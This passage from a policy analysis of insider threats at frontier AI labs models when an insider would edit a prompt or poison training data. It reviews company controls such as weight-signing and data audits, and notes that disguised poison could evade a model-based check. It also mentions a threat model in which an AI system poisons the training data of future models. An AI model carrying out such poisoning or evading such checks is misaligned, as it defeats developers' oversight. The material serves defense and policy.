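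Strengthening defenses against the least harmful route can increase the expected harm by pushing an insider toward a more harmful one. For example, an insider might face an expected penalty for discovery worth 0.2 months of effect for a prompt edit and 9.5 months for poisoned data. The net payoff is 0.18 for the prompt edit and 0.10 for the poisoned data, so the insider edits the prompt. If the company doubles its discovery rate for prompt edits, that payoff falls to 0.03. The insider then switches to poisoned data, and the expected effect rises from 0.32 months to 2.8.

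Better prompt control would increase the total months of effect if more than about 5% of would-be prompt editors switched to poisoning data. Once the discovery rate for poisoned data reaches 0.1 a month, this threshold rises to about 20%. Switching in the other direction helps the defender, because an insider who edits the prompt instead of poisoning data does much less lasting damage.

Many insiders can't switch between routes. An engineer who can write to one dataset may have no access to the live prompt, and the reverse is also common. Switching matters most for executives and for states with several recruits, because they can choose among routes. This is a reason to limit how many routes any one person can reach, even where each route has its own control.

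### What companies do about insiders

Anthropic has set dated goals for several of these controls. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aimed to have central records of all its critical AI development work by January 2027. AI systems would search the records for worrying behavior by insiders, "both human and AI", and for signs that someone had manipulated training. If the company meets the goal, it will have much of what Forethought's Plan A requires, though the goal doesn't specify whether the records will be tamper-proof or how long the company will keep them.

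Anthropic is further along in detecting model swaps. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes a concern that very sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training. By October 2026 the company had a prototype that ran on live traffic and checked whether outputs came from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all internal token traffic to and from its models, which caught one rare and harmless fault. This shows that signing can detect a real discrepancy, but nobody had deliberately concealed that fault.

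Anthropic ran an oversight process on a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards, looking for serious conflicts with the published principles for its model Claude. The process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. A later run on another sample also found nothing.

The decision is understandable, but finding nothing is a weak reason to stop looking for a rare event. The process searched for conflicts that Claude could detect, so it would probably have missed carefully disguised poison. But it also added to the risk of discovery that insiders had to consider. Running it occasionally, at times staff could not predict, would preserve some of the deterrence and cost much less.

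Anthropic's earlier *Frontier Model Security* recommended two-person control for every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. No one would have permanent access to critical systems, and employees would have to ask a coworker for temporary access. In its May 2025 security standard, which mainly concerned the theft of model weights, Anthropic promised strong controls against basic insider risk but excluded sophisticated insiders.

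OpenAI's recent insider case also concerned secrets. In October 2026, US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to record conversations using a device hidden in a conference room. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies* reports that the charge was under a recording law and did not allege theft of trade secrets, and that his lawyer called the allegations out of character. OpenAI said it had found no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, in a statement reproduced in Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026).

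The case still offers some evidence about access. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites former staff and others who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, and that employees had raised such concerns since before late 2022. In August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders and that its recent actions show the program is working. After the arrest, researchers interviewed in DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026) called for tighter limits on what employees can access.

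Companies also train staff to recognize recruitment attempts. Mint describes an OpenAI training scenario in which a spy befriends an employee at a playground. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings. Such training may make it harder for a state to recruit an insider, but it does little about an executive or an employee with a grievance.

An outside commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, places frontier companies' security at roughly level 3 on a five-level scale from the research organization RAND. Level 3 means protection against criminal groups and insiders but not against the strongest states. RAND designed the scale to measure protection against the theft of model weights, so a company could reach level 3 while doing little to keep its training data trustworthy.

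Formal safety policies focus on dangers other than tampering. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025, and the thresholds it describes concern dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Some related work does cover tampering. According to METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026), one of the eight routes to sabotage that Anthropic had considered is an AI system poisoning the training data of future models. Data records and approvals would also help against a human insider, but a company that designs them only to watch its AI agents may leave its senior staff unobserved.

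### What governments do

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to do four things. Intelligence agencies and private specialists would attack companies' systems in authorized exercises. These would begin with one or two volunteer companies and might become compulsory for large federal contractors in the third year. NIST would write voluntary standards at three levels, the lowest designed to defend against opponents with up to $1 million and about ten skilled people, and the highest against states that can spend nearly $1 billion. A new center would let companies and agencies share reports of attacks, with legal protection for sharing details of data poisoning. Research agencies would fund programs on detection, infrastructure and AI control.

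Integrity standards would cover what RAND's scale leaves out. They would also give customers something to ask for, such as proof that a service is running the approved weights and prompt. Voluntary standards can do little about an executive who chooses to ignore them, but a government could require compliance in its contracts.

US policy had gone in a somewhat different direction by late 2026. A June 2 executive order set up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), describes it as a continuation of earlier voluntary commitments, now centered on cybersecurity and national security. The government kept the framework's text private. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish it in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition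 Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), companies hold submitted models in high-security environments during a 30-day review, with detailed access logs and limits on their own employees' access. If that is accurate, the review would make the weights harder to change while it lasts, but it would not remove poison that entered the model earlier. While the rulebook stays private, the public can't know whether anyone checks that the weights a company releases match the ones the government reviewed.
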